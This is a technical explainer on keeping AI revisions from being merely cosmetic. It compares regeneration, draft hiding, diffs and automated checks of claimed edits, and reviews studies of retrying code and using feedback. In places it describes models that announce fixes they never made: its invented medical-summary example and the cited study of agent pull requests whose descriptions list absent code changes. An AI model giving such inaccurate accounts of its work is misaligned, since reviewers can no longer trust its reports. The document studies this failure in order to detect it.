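# Making AI revisions change what a critique asks for: regeneration, hidden drafts, diffs and checks on claimed edits

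## What a cosmetic revision is, and four ways to prevent one

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. In many systems, a person, a program or another model then examines this first output (the *draft*) and writes comments on it (the *critique*), and the original model writes a new version (the *revision*). *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model for all three jobs and repeated the cycle up to four times.

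A common failure in the cycle is a cosmetic revision, in which the model returns nearly the same text in slightly different words and may claim to have fixed the problem. Developers have four main ways to prevent this. They can have the model write the whole text again, hide the old draft from it, require it to list its edits, or run a program that checks whether the announced changes appear in the new text.

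These differ largely in the *context*, which is all the text a model receives before it writes its next output. A model behind an ordinary interface keeps nothing from one call to the next, so somebody has to paste a draft back in before the model can revise it, usually with the task above the draft and the critique below. Over several rounds the context grows. Madaan and colleagues first define a refinement step that takes the task, the latest draft and its feedback. The version they ran also includes all earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the task, the current draft, its feedback and the retained history as four separate inputs. A *history reset* empties the history but keeps the current draft and its feedback. For most purposes one round is enough, with task $x$, draft $y_0$,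 critique $c$ and revision $y_1$.

### Five outcomes, and a claim that may not match

Here is an invented example. The task asks for a four-sentence summary of a medical trial, with the trial report attached. The draft reads:

> Researchers tested a new treatment in hospital patients with pneumonia. The treatment cut hospital stays by 40%. Side effects occurred in 3 patients. The treatment saves lives.

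The critique makes three requests. The summary should state the sample size, which was 84. It should give the absolute figures behind the percentage, a fall from 10 days to 6. And it should drop the claim about saving lives, because the trial did not measure deaths. The critique leaves out the side effects, since the draft reports them correctly. The model replies with this:

> Investigators evaluated a novel therapy in hospital patients with pneumonia. The therapy reduced hospitalisation time by 40%. Adverse effects appeared in 3 patients. The therapy is life-saving.

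Underneath, it announces that it has added the sample size, given the absolute figures and removed the claim about saving lives.

None of that is true. Nearly half the words are new, but all three faults are still there. This is a *cosmetic revision*, which changes the wording but leaves the criticised fault in place. It is one of five things that can happen to a draft.

The simplest failed revision is an unchanged output. Jiang and colleagues count an output as recurring, a related case, only when it is byte-identical to an earlier failed draft. A cosmetic revision is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which measures how models do over repeated attempts with feedback, includes an example. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the role of a strength coach for women, and a user from a men's netball team asked it for a training plan. The model correctly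 refused, but the grading rules required it to base the refusal explicitly on the user's gender. Every later attempt reworded the refusal and still cited the netball team, and the same requirement failed five times out of five.

A partial fix would add the 84 patients and leave the other two requests unmet. A full fix would meet all three requests and keep what was right. A fix can also break something else, such as when a summary meets every request but no longer mentions the side effects. Yen and colleagues followed GPT-5.2 through five attempts at reviewing a podcast script under 18 requirements. The number of failed requirements fell from four to one, but the fifth attempt repaired the last outstanding fault and broke a requirement that the third and fourth attempts had met. In the same work, more than a fifth of 842 revisions satisfied none of the outstanding requests.

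The announcement under the revised summary is a *claimed fix*, a statement by the model that it made a change. It needs its own column in the records, because it can accompany any of the five outcomes, and a model can also fix a fault without mentioning it. A model can even describe a fault correctly and still not fix it. In one coding run in *Seq@K*, the feedback showed the function name that the tests were calling. On its fourth attempt, Qwen3 Coder Flash correctly described the mismatch between that name and its own, but submitted code that still used the wrong name.

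Outside tests, AI coding agents seem to rarely claim changes they didn't make. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description attached. Their score flagged 1.7% as highly inconsistent, though this figure is rough because the score found only about 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Among 432 requests that annotators judged partly or wholly misaligned, the most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the code did not contain.

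### What each protocol sends to the model

Ordinary revision draws the new text from $p(y \mid x, y_0, c)$, the model's distribution over texts given the task, the draft and the critique. There are good reasons to include the draft, but it also makes the new text more likely to resemble it, an effect called *anchoring*. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measures anchoring by the textual similarity between consecutive attempts. Each protocol in the table changes the model's input, its required output, or what happens after the revision.

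| Protocol | What the model sees | What it must produce | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revision | Task, draft, critique | A revised text | $y_1 \sim p(y \mid x, y_0, c)$ |
| Regeneration, draft visible | The same, plus an instruction to start over | The whole text | $y_1 \sim p(y \mid x, y_0, c)$ |
| Draft hiding | Task and critique | The whole text | $y_1 \sim p(y \mid x, c)$ |
| Blind resampling | Task only | The whole text | $y_1 \sim p(y \mid x)$ |
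| Diff | Task, draft, critique | A set of edits $e$, which software applies | $e \sim p(e \mid x, y_0, c)$, then $y_1 = \mathrm{apply}(e, y_0)$ |
| Claim check | Whatever the revision step used | A text and a list of stated changes $s$ | $\mathrm{check}(s, y_0, y_1)$ |

*Regeneration* means writing the whole output again instead of editing it. Under this definition, the earlier draft may or may not stay in the model's context. If it stays, only the wording of the instruction differs from ordinary revision, and the draft can still anchor the new output. Removing the draft is a different protocol, and a result about one protocol may not hold for the other.

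Papers use "from scratch" both for blind resampling and for regeneration in which the model is told about its earlier attempt, so anyone comparing their results has to read the prompts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) defines regenerating from scratch as a function of the user's first message alone, so the model sees neither its old response nor the complaint about it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also describes a baseline as regenerating from scratch, but its printed prompt tells the model that it has already attempted the problem and includes a field headed "Your previous solution". The listing leaves some doubt about what fills that field.

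If the developer of the summary tool asks for regeneration but leaves the draft in the prompt, the model receives the trial report, the three requests, an instruction to start over, and a four-sentence draft that already answers the task. It may well produce the reworded version above.

*Draft hiding* removes those four sentences or replaces them with a placeholder or a summary. The model then receives the report and the three requests. Because it cannot see the claim about saving lives, it may respond to the request to drop it by writing that the trial did not show that the treatment saves lives, which nobody asked for. Hiding is rarely complete, though, because a critique usually contains parts of the draft. The larger danger is that a new four-sentence summary may well omit the side effects, since they are one fact among many in the report and nothing in the context marks them as worth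 keeping. If the task had come without the report, the draft would have been the only record of those 3 patients.

Losses of this sort occur in practice. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising research papers, reports that the system's rewriting model tended to shorten a paper drastically when it had to output the whole thing. A model can also drop content while it has the full draft in view. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) tracked individual claims as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revised paragraphs. A judging model had labelled about a third of the retracted claims as supported by the evidence. The count is small, with 34 retractions under the default prompt.

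*Blind resampling* sends the model the original prompt again, without the critique. A second summary might mention the 84 patients by luck, or it might say again that the treatment saves lives, so the method needs a way to recognise a good result. It also needs randomness, because under greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next piece of text, the same prompt gives the same draft. Verma ran into this problem and sampled the retries at temperature 0.8, a setting that allows less probable words to be chosen.

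A *diff* is a structured list of the places where two versions differ, or of the edits that turn one into the other. In *Excision Score*, Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) define a single edit as an operation, a location and, where needed, some new material. The summary needs only three edits: insert "84" before "hospital patients", insert "from 10 days to 6" after "40%", and delete the last sentence. The side-effect sentence survives because no edit touches it. However, the model may misquote the passage it wants to replace, or give "The treatment" as the location when that phrase occurs twice in the draft. *RINI* (2026), which repairs research proposals this way, uses software to confirm that each quoted passage exists exactly once, and keeps the original if the check fails. Even a valid diff can do nothing useful, such as replacing "cut" with "reduced".

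A *claim check* leaves the writing step unchanged and afterwards turns each change the model says it made into something a program can look for in $y_0$ and $y_1$. On the cosmetic revision, it would search for 84, 10 days and 6, and find none of them. The third claim is harder to check, because a program that only confirms that the words "saves lives" are absent would pass a text that says "life-saving". The check also wouldn't detect a missing side-effect sentence, because the model made no claim about it.

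A developer can combine these methods, for example by hiding the draft and then checking the claimed edits, or by asking for a diff and then doing the same check.

### Why the amount of change is a poor guide

It is tempting to detect cosmetic revisions by measuring how far the text has moved. The usual tool is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counting whole words and ignoring punctuation, the cosmetic summary is 13 edits away from the draft, all of them substitutions. Compare a full fix:

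> Researchers tested a new treatment in 84 hospital patients with pneumonia. The treatment cut hospital stays from 10 days to 6. Three patients had side effects.

This version includes every change the critique asked for and differs from the original by 10 word edits (six insertions and four deletions). That is fewer edits than in the version that included none of the requested changes.

Raw distances grow with the length of the text, so researchers usually convert them to a *similarity ratio* between 0 and 1. One common ratio divides the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. That gives 0.52 for the cosmetic version and 0.66 for the full fix. Another doubles the number of words that the two texts share in the same order and divides by their combined length, which gives 0.52 and 0.82. Verma applies a ratio of the second kind to code and treats anything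 above 0.95 as near-identical. This is a sound way to detect near-copies, but either ratio would rank these two summaries the wrong way round if used to measure whether the model followed the critique.

Word counts don't reliably identify a cosmetic revision either. The cosmetic summary has 27 words, the same number as the draft. Jiang and colleagues define a "zero action" as a revision that leaves the word count unchanged, and they note that the text itself may have changed. Counting edits is also misleading, because one purposeful change can take several operations. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (Tian, Potter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "in a week" becoming "in a few weeks", which software may record as an insertion and a replacement. The full fix above has ten word-level operations but only three meaningful changes.

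The same problem arises when a benchmark scores a revision by comparing it with a correct one. The two share most of their text, so almost any output scores well. In an example from Gruzinov and colleagues, a model that has to replace one word in a long passage replaces a different one, yet still scores close to the maximum on the standard measures. They also cite an earlier benchmark on factual updates, where copying the source unchanged scored 77.4 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. *Reviser* (2026), which trains models to edit through cursor movements, similarly reports that none of its models beat copying the input on one editing benchmark.

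A large change can also make a text worse. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays on self-driving cars with revisions by three models, all based on the same expert comments. They measured how far the mix of words shifted, with 0 meaning no shift. The students' revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3, while Claude Haiku, the least distorting of the three models, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision. The models sometimes changed the argument itself, even when asked only to correct grammar. One grammar edit changed a student's claim that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons into a claim that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

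Asking a second model which version is better also doesn't reliably show which one fixed the fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted known faults in good answers and had models repair them with and without feedback. They then asked a judging model whether each version fixed the fault and which of the two was better. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge preferred it just 54.6% of the time for the stronger of the two repairing models. On complaints from real conversations the figure was 34%, but it deserves less weight because the labels for "fixed" agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. The versions written without feedback contained proportionally more style changes, and the judge tended to favour them.

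The remaining step is to check the text for each requested change in turn, and then to check what should have stayed the same. The second check is easy to underestimate. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) uses a checker that accepts an edit as mere polishing only if the claims keep their strength and scope as well as their numbers and citations. A summary revised to say that the treatment "may have cut" hospital stays from 10 days to 6 would fail that test, because it keeps the figures but weakens a claim that the critique never questioned.

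## Starting again after a program fails its tests

Much of the evidence on starting again comes from code, because a computer can test a short program in seconds, while a person has to read a revised summary to find out whether it follows the critique. The usual method for code is *self-repair*, in which the model receives its failed program and the test output and tries to correct the program. In blind resampling, the model tries again without seeing either.

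A model that gets several tries will solve more tasks even if nobody tells it what went wrong, so comparing self-repair with a single attempt, as developers often do, doesn't show whether the repair itself helped. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with an equal number of independent programs. On APPS, a set of programming puzzles, when GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts and repaired each one once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. When it wrote two drafts and repaired each ten times, the ratio fell to 0.97. Extra attempts helped more when GPT-4 used them to write new first drafts than when it used them to keep repairing the same program.

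The repair prompt in that comparison includes both the model's old program and the test output, so the comparison can't show whether seeing the program hinders the model or seeing the output helps it.

### Four ways to retry

Verma separated the two with a placebo, as in a drug trial. When a program failed, the model received the original task plus one of four additions:

- Blind resampling: nothing.
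- Placebo: the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect, with no details.
- Feedback: the failed program and the real test output, which gave the failing input, the expected value and the value that the program returned.
- Reflection: the same as feedback, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

The difference between blind resampling and the placebo is the effect of seeing the failed program, and the difference between the placebo and feedback is the effect of the test output. Blind resampling is the right control because it allows the same number of attempts without giving the model new information.

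The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The main benchmark was MBPP+, which has 378 short Python tasks. All four conditions started from the same first attempts and allowed up to eight retries per task, stopping once a program passed. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end, with output tokens (pieces of text) in brackets.

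| Model size | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.566 | 0.749 (63k) | 0.688 (90k) | 0.688 (129k) | 0.688 (345k) |
| 3B | 0.598 | 0.778 (76k) | 0.709 (89k) | 0.735 (84k) | 0.743 (284k) |
| 7B | 0.709 | 0.820 (49k) | 0.802 (59k) | 0.810 (55k) | 0.828 (122k) |

The smallest model failed 164 tasks on its first attempt. Blind resampling then solved 69 of them, while each of the other conditions solved 46. Feedback therefore gained 12.2 percentage points over a single attempt, less than the 18.3 points gained by blind resampling. At 7B, the conditions were nearly level, and reflection solved only three more tasks than blind resampling.

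In Verma's experiments, feedback from test output scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points above the placebo as the models grew, and none of these differences was statistically significant. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) did find a benefit in three models of 0.5B to 1.5B. Out of 290 cases, real facts from running the program rescued a net 15 more than a generic placebo did. The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. İşcan used only cases in which eight sampled programs had already failed, which excluded tasks that blind resampling could solve quickly, while Verma's retries included tasks on which one more try would have been enough.

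Blind resampling also used the fewest output tokens at every model size, partly because it succeeded sooner and stopped. Verma's headline reduction of 2.5 to 5.5 times applies only to the comparison with reflection. Blind resampling used about half as many output tokens as ordinary feedback at 1.5B, but only around 10% fewer at 3B and 7B. These counts exclude the input, which is longer in every condition that includes the failed program.

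About half of the total gain came in the first two retries, and almost none remained by the seventh. Verma recommends stopping after about two.

### Copying the failed program

Seeing the old program probably hurt because the model anchored on it. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Reflection produced roughly a third fewer near-copies than feedback, and at 3B and 7B it was also the most successful of the three conditions that showed the program. The similarity measure compares only the text of the code, so it would not detect a wrong idea that the model carried over into a newly written program.

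Verma tested several other possible explanations. To check whether long prompts simply distract small models, Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt, which made no significant difference to the success rate. Verma also checked whether the models were worse at using extra context because they ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in about four bits. At 16-bit precision, the 1.5B model lost 6.3 points with feedback, compared with 6.1 in compressed form. The penalty also appeared in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the placebo trailed blind resampling by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B.

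Across the six configurations, the penalty shrank as first attempts got better, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that a bad first program is a worse anchor. But part of the pattern arises because a weak model fails more first attempts, so more of its tasks reach the stage where a penalty can occur. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B had 80% of tasks left to retry, compared with 29% for Qwen 7B. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks that the model first failed lowers the correlation to about 0.59. The adjusted penalty is between 14% and 18% of failed tasks for the four weaker configurations, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. The penalty probably does shrink in better models, but the evidence comes mostly from those last two configurations.

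These results may not hold for larger codebases or larger models. Verma worked alone and tested small models on functions short enough to rewrite in one go. In a large codebase, starting again could mean discarding hours of sound work. Larger models may also make better use of error messages. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) found that repair matched or beat five independent samples in three models with at least 32B total parameters, but not in an 8B model. That comparison is flawed, though, because the repairs used greedy decoding and the independent samples used a temperature of 0.8.

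### What feedback has to make up for

Copying a failed attempt can lower a model's chance of success. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has three independent tries at a task and each succeeds 30% of the time. All three fail with probability $0.7^3 = 0.34$, so the model succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 30% if the later tries only copy the first.

Now suppose the model sees its failed program and copies it in half of its retries. A copy fails again. The other retries still succeed 30% of the time, so the success rate of an average retry is 15%. The total falls to

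$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.85^2 = 0.49.$$

To get back to 66%, feedback has to raise the success rate of the non-copied retries from 30% to 60%. More generally, if an independent try succeeds with probability $p$ and a share $c$ of retries are copies, the break-even rate is $p/(1-c)$. With $p$ at 30%, Verma's range for near-identical retries puts the break-even rate between 45% and 94%. Those figures are probably too high, because changing a single character can fix a program, so a near-identical retry can succeed. When the break-even rate exceeds 100%, even perfect feedback can't match independent tries. This happens, for example, if half the retries are copies and an independent try succeeds more than half the time.

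The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that every task is equally hard. Independence is a reasonable assumption for blind samples on a single task, because each starts afresh from the same prompt. Equal difficulty is much less realistic. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured solve rates was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the simple formula is an upper bound whenever difficulty varies.

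The same thing happens in the invented example if half the tasks have a 50% success rate and the other half 10%. The average is still 30%, but three independent tries solve 57% of tasks instead of 66%. With half the retries copied, the figure falls to 45%, so copying lowers it by 12 percentage points instead of 16.

### When to abandon a draft

A developer can also let the model repair its program for a while and then start again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose a rule for when to do this. At each attempt, they take the problems that are still unsolved and measure what share of them the model solves, a definition set out in the appendix to *The Debugging Decay Index*. They then fit a curve to these shares:

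$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of debugging attempts, $E_0$ is the success rate of the first program, and $\lambda$ is the speed of the decline. The rule calls for a fresh start once the curve has lost a chosen percentage $\theta$ of its starting value, which happens at

$$t_\theta = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(100/(100-\theta)\right)}{\lambda} \right\rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole attempt. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda$ was 1.11. A 50% loss corresponds to 0.62 attempts, which rounds up to 1, and an 80% loss to 1.44, which rounds up to 2. After that many attempts, the system clears the whole conversation and sends only the original problem. The model therefore writes the first program after a restart without seeing its earlier attempts, and can then repair it.

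Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts with or without a restart. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, restarting at the 50% threshold raised Llama 3.1 8B from 72.6% to 82.3%, or 16 more problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B rose from 84.1% to 92.1%. Across nine models and two thresholds, restarting beat uninterrupted repair in 16 of 18 results and solved one fewer problem in each of the other two.

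These results support restarting, but they don't show that the formula picks the right moment. The comparison was with repair that never restarted, so restarting at an arbitrary point or drawing six blind samples might have worked just as well. Adnan and Kuhn also worked out the timing on the same benchmark they used to test it. The rule helps little when a model rarely fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve.

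The falling curve is also weaker evidence than it looks, because easy problems leave the pool first. The success rate on the remaining problems therefore drops even if the model repairs just as well as before. In the invented set where half the tasks have a 50% success rate and half 10%, independent tries by the same model solve 30% of the tasks in the first round, 24% of the remainder in the second and 19% in the third. To show that repair itself is wearing out, an experiment would have to compare repair with blind samples on the same leftover problems.

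### When nothing can pick the good sample

Verma counted a task as solved if any of up to nine programs passed, and the tests identified the one that did. Without the tests, a developer would have up to nine programs and no way of knowing which to use. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt, which researchers call *coverage*, keeps rising with more samples, but the user receives only one answer.

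Coverage can be much higher than the quality of that answer would suggest. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage on mathematics problems with thousands of samples per problem, but the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. Bay and Yearick found a similar gap for a 1B model with 256 attempts per problem, where coverage reached 88% but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. Their explanation is that a vote settles on the model's most frequent answer. If that answer is wrong, further samples only make it more certain to win.

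Tests that sometimes accept wrong programs create a milder form of the problem. Let $a$ be the chance that a sample is correct and passes, and $s$ the chance that it passes at all. If the system picks at random among the programs that pass, Iyengar shows that its success rate on a task after $N$ samples is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Suppose again that 30% of programs are correct, and that the tests accept all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. Then $a$ is 0.30 and $s$ is 0.37. Three tries succeed 61% of the time instead of 66%, and no number of tries can raise the figure above 81%.

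In practice, more than 10% of wrong programs can pass the tests, and the share tends to rise as models improve. On HumanEval's original tests, Iyengar found that it was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Having a model write more tests may not help much. *Verification Trap* (2026) looked at programming problems whose statements contained a false premise, with 64 candidate programs for each. On one benchmark, it found almost no change in how often the selection missed a correct program when the number of model-written tests rose from 5 to 30. The extra tests often still left out the cases that would have exposed the false premise.

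Prose seldom comes with a test suite, but for the medical summary, the three requests in the critique could serve as a rough test of each new sample. If a summary written without the critique had a 30% chance of meeting each request, independently of the others, it would meet all three about once in 37 tries.

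## Revising with a critique that tells the model something new

Verma's small models gained almost nothing from seeing test output, but larger models given more informative critiques can gain a great deal. The broadest evidence comes from Yen and colleagues, who tested 16 models on seven benchmarks covering code, instruction-following, medicine, research reports and reasoning from specialist documents.

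They compare two ways of spending a fixed number of attempts, $K$. *Pass@K* is the coverage that a model reaches with $K$ blind samples. *Seq@K* is the share of tasks that it solves within $K$ attempts when each new attempt follows the earlier ones and the feedback on them. If $y_1$ is the first attempt and $c_1$ the feedback on it, the model draws attempt $t$ from

$$p(y \mid x) \ \text{ under Pass@}K, \qquad p(y \mid x, y_1, c_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, c_{t-1}) \ \text{ under Seq@}K.$$

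A model that gains a lot from extra independent attempts may gain little from extra attempts with feedback, or the reverse. Across 26 model-benchmark pairings, the gain from four extra independent attempts had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the gain from four extra attempts with feedback. This estimate is imprecise, partly because 11 of the pairings gained nothing from independent attempts.

### A critic that has the grading criteria

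The most useful comparison uses domain-reasoning tasks from *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long, unfamiliar documents. Experts wrote documents containing invented or obscure knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and then set tasks that depend on them. Each domain-reasoning task has about 17 requirements on average, and an answer must meet all of them.

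Yen and colleagues gave five models 30 of these tasks under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of requirements failed in a model's first attempt that its best later attempt met.

| Model | Independent attempts | Bare failure notice | Critic without the criteria | Critic with the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 74.6 |
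| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 72.2 |
| All five | 36.5 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 73.8 |

A critic without the grading criteria did no better overall than starting again. It helped two of the models and hurt the other three. A critic with the criteria doubled the share of repaired requirements and helped every model.

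For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the last two columns also differ in the style of the critique, because the critic with the criteria gave direct instructions while the one without them asked leading questions. For the other three models, both critics asked questions and the gap was still between 28 and 42 points, so the style of the critique can't explain it.

The effect on whole tasks was also large. Opus 4.7 solved 6.7% of the tasks in five independent attempts and 50% in five attempts with its best form of feedback. GPT-5.2 went from 13.3% to 30%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Yen and colleagues chose the best feedback setting on the same tasks they used to score it. Their cost comparison on these tasks also favours feedback, but it leaves out the cost of running the critic.

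A critic who has the grading criteria knows how the draft will be judged. That is realistic when the critic is a client who knows exactly what they want or an editor enforcing a house style. When a developer asks a second model to comment on a draft without telling it what the reader needs, the situation is closer to the column where the critique made no overall difference.

### What a bare failure notice is worth

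On the domain-reasoning tasks, telling a model only that it had failed was no better than blind resampling. In code, the result depended on the model. Yen and colleagues used MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, which are harder versions of two benchmarks from the previous section. In both, the model writes one function and then a second that builds on it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in five attempts, with MBPP Pro first and HumanEval Pro second.

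| Model | Independent attempts | Bare failure notice | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 / 35.8 | 80.7 / 61.7 | 98.5 / 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 / 25.0 | 62.2 / 33.3 | 97.8 / 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 / 34.2 | 58.5 / 37.5 | 77.0 / 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 / 32.5 | 48.1 / 32.5 | 67.4 / 45.8 |

Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 points on one benchmark and 26 on the other after being told only that its solution had failed the hidden tests. Verma's placebo was essentially the same message, but small models did worse with it than with blind resampling. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out why its code failed. Independent attempts by a capable model probably also tend to share the same misreading of a task, and a failure notice gives the model a reason to look for another reading.

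DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash received the same message, and their scores changed by at most 3.3 points. When the feedback showed the failing call, the expected output and the actual output, both models gained between 13 and 23 points over independent attempts.

### Revisions that ignore or overshoot the critique

Even informative feedback did not always lead to a change in the code. In the coding runs, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the attempt that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

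The 842 revisions mentioned earlier came from code, instruction-following and domain reasoning. They divide as follows:

- 22% satisfied none of the outstanding requests.
- 34% satisfied at least one, fully or partly.
- 44% satisfied all of them.

In one of their examples, an assistant is instructed to give advice on side jobs and decline any other topic. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question and received feedback that it should have declined. In each revision, the model kept arguing that painting still matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. It failed the same requirement five times. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added a refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

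Revisions that satisfied every request could still fail by breaking a requirement that the previous version had met. This happened mostly in instruction-following and domain reasoning, where an answer has many requirements to meet. On the podcast-review task that GPT-5.2 never passed, Opus 4.7's first attempt failed two requirements. Its second attempt fixed both but broke a third requirement, its next attempt fixed that but broke a fourth, and its fourth attempt passed. Stopping after one round of feedback would have returned a review with a fault that the original didn't have.

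Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels behind these percentages, using instructions that the researchers developed partly from 14 hand-read examples. Claude Sonnet independently labelled 165 of the revisions and chose the same category 80% of the time, but agreement was much weaker on domain reasoning. No person labelled the full set, and three of the models being tested were also Claude models. The counts of identical code don't depend on these labels, because a program can compare two files exactly.

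### Revising an answer with nothing new to go on

If a useful critique works by supplying information, a second attempt without new information should achieve little. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, using the same two-pass design for models and people. A model or person first answers a question, then sees it again with an earlier answer, which can be their own or come from another person or model. They decide whether to keep or change that answer, with no hint about whether it was right.

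The three tasks were guessing the 1-to-10 rating that went with a film review, choosing which of four explanations fits a given answer to a maths question, and working out the order of events. The people were crowdworkers without specialist training, usually four or five per question.

Tao and colleagues express the change between passes as *information gain*, measured in bits. For the multiple-choice task, they run each model ten times and compare how often it gives the correct answer, $y^*$, in each pass:

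$$\Delta I = \log_2 p_2(y^*) - \log_2 p_1(y^*).$$

A model that was right in five runs out of ten and then in eight would gain $\log_2(0.8/0.5) = 0.68$ bits. For the ratings, Tao and colleagues use $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(E_1/E_2)$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the average squared errors in the two passes. They acknowledge that these measures only restate accuracy and error on a common scale, so they aren't separate evidence.

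The average person improved on all three tasks. Squared error on the film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00, a gain of 0.14 bits. Accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on the maths explanations and from 38.2% to 40% on the order of events. All five models in the main experiment got worse at the film ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error, for example, rose from 1.59 to 2.06, a loss of 0.18 bits. On the maths explanations, the models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. However, people started from a weaker position on the ratings, and even their improved error was higher than the first-pass error of four of the five models.

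A stricter test compared each model's revisions with new answers written without seeing the old one. On both the maths task and the order-of-events task, the two were statistically indistinguishable for four of the five models, the exception being Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Revising lowered its maths accuracy by 2 points and raised its accuracy on the order of events from 53.0% to 54.8%. Tao and colleagues overlook this second result when they write that revision never produced a significant improvement.

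Their explanation is that a model's first answer came from the question, so showing the model that answer again gives it no new information about the truth. This can't be the full explanation, because people in the same position did improve, and a second look gives anyone another chance to think, even without new facts. But some of the human gain may have come from seeing a second opinion, which is new information. The statistics on agreement between people pool those who revised their own answers with those who revised somebody else's, and the main results may do the same.

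The prompt also put the models at a disadvantage by presenting the earlier answer as another annotator's and asking the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues asked for changes only where the model could identify a specific error, the models revised much less often, and the loss on film ratings shrank but did not disappear.

Four of the five models (Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025. An appendix adds two newer models, but only on the maths task, where GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These small losses suggest that the pattern persists in newer models, but they don't show whether those models still get worse at the film ratings, where the losses were greatest.

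A model that critiques its own draft is in much the same position, since it gets no outside information. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that, in models from 1.5B to 7B parameters, self-criticism does worse than voting over independent answers when both use the same number of tokens.

Tao and colleagues then told their models whether each first answer was right, without revealing the correct answer. On the maths task, this raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided revision. Much of the gain came from leaving correct answers alone, which the models did at least 97% of the time. They were worse at replacing wrong answers. A random guess among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was right 41% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Llama and Mistral only 17%.

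### What the model lacks may already be in its prompt

Other experiments vary how much a critique reveals, and more information generally produces more repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave three levels of feedback on faults they had planted in good answers. Their smaller model, Qwen3-8B, repaired 49% of the faults without feedback, 60% when told that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, already repaired 86% without feedback, so full instructions added only about 9 points.

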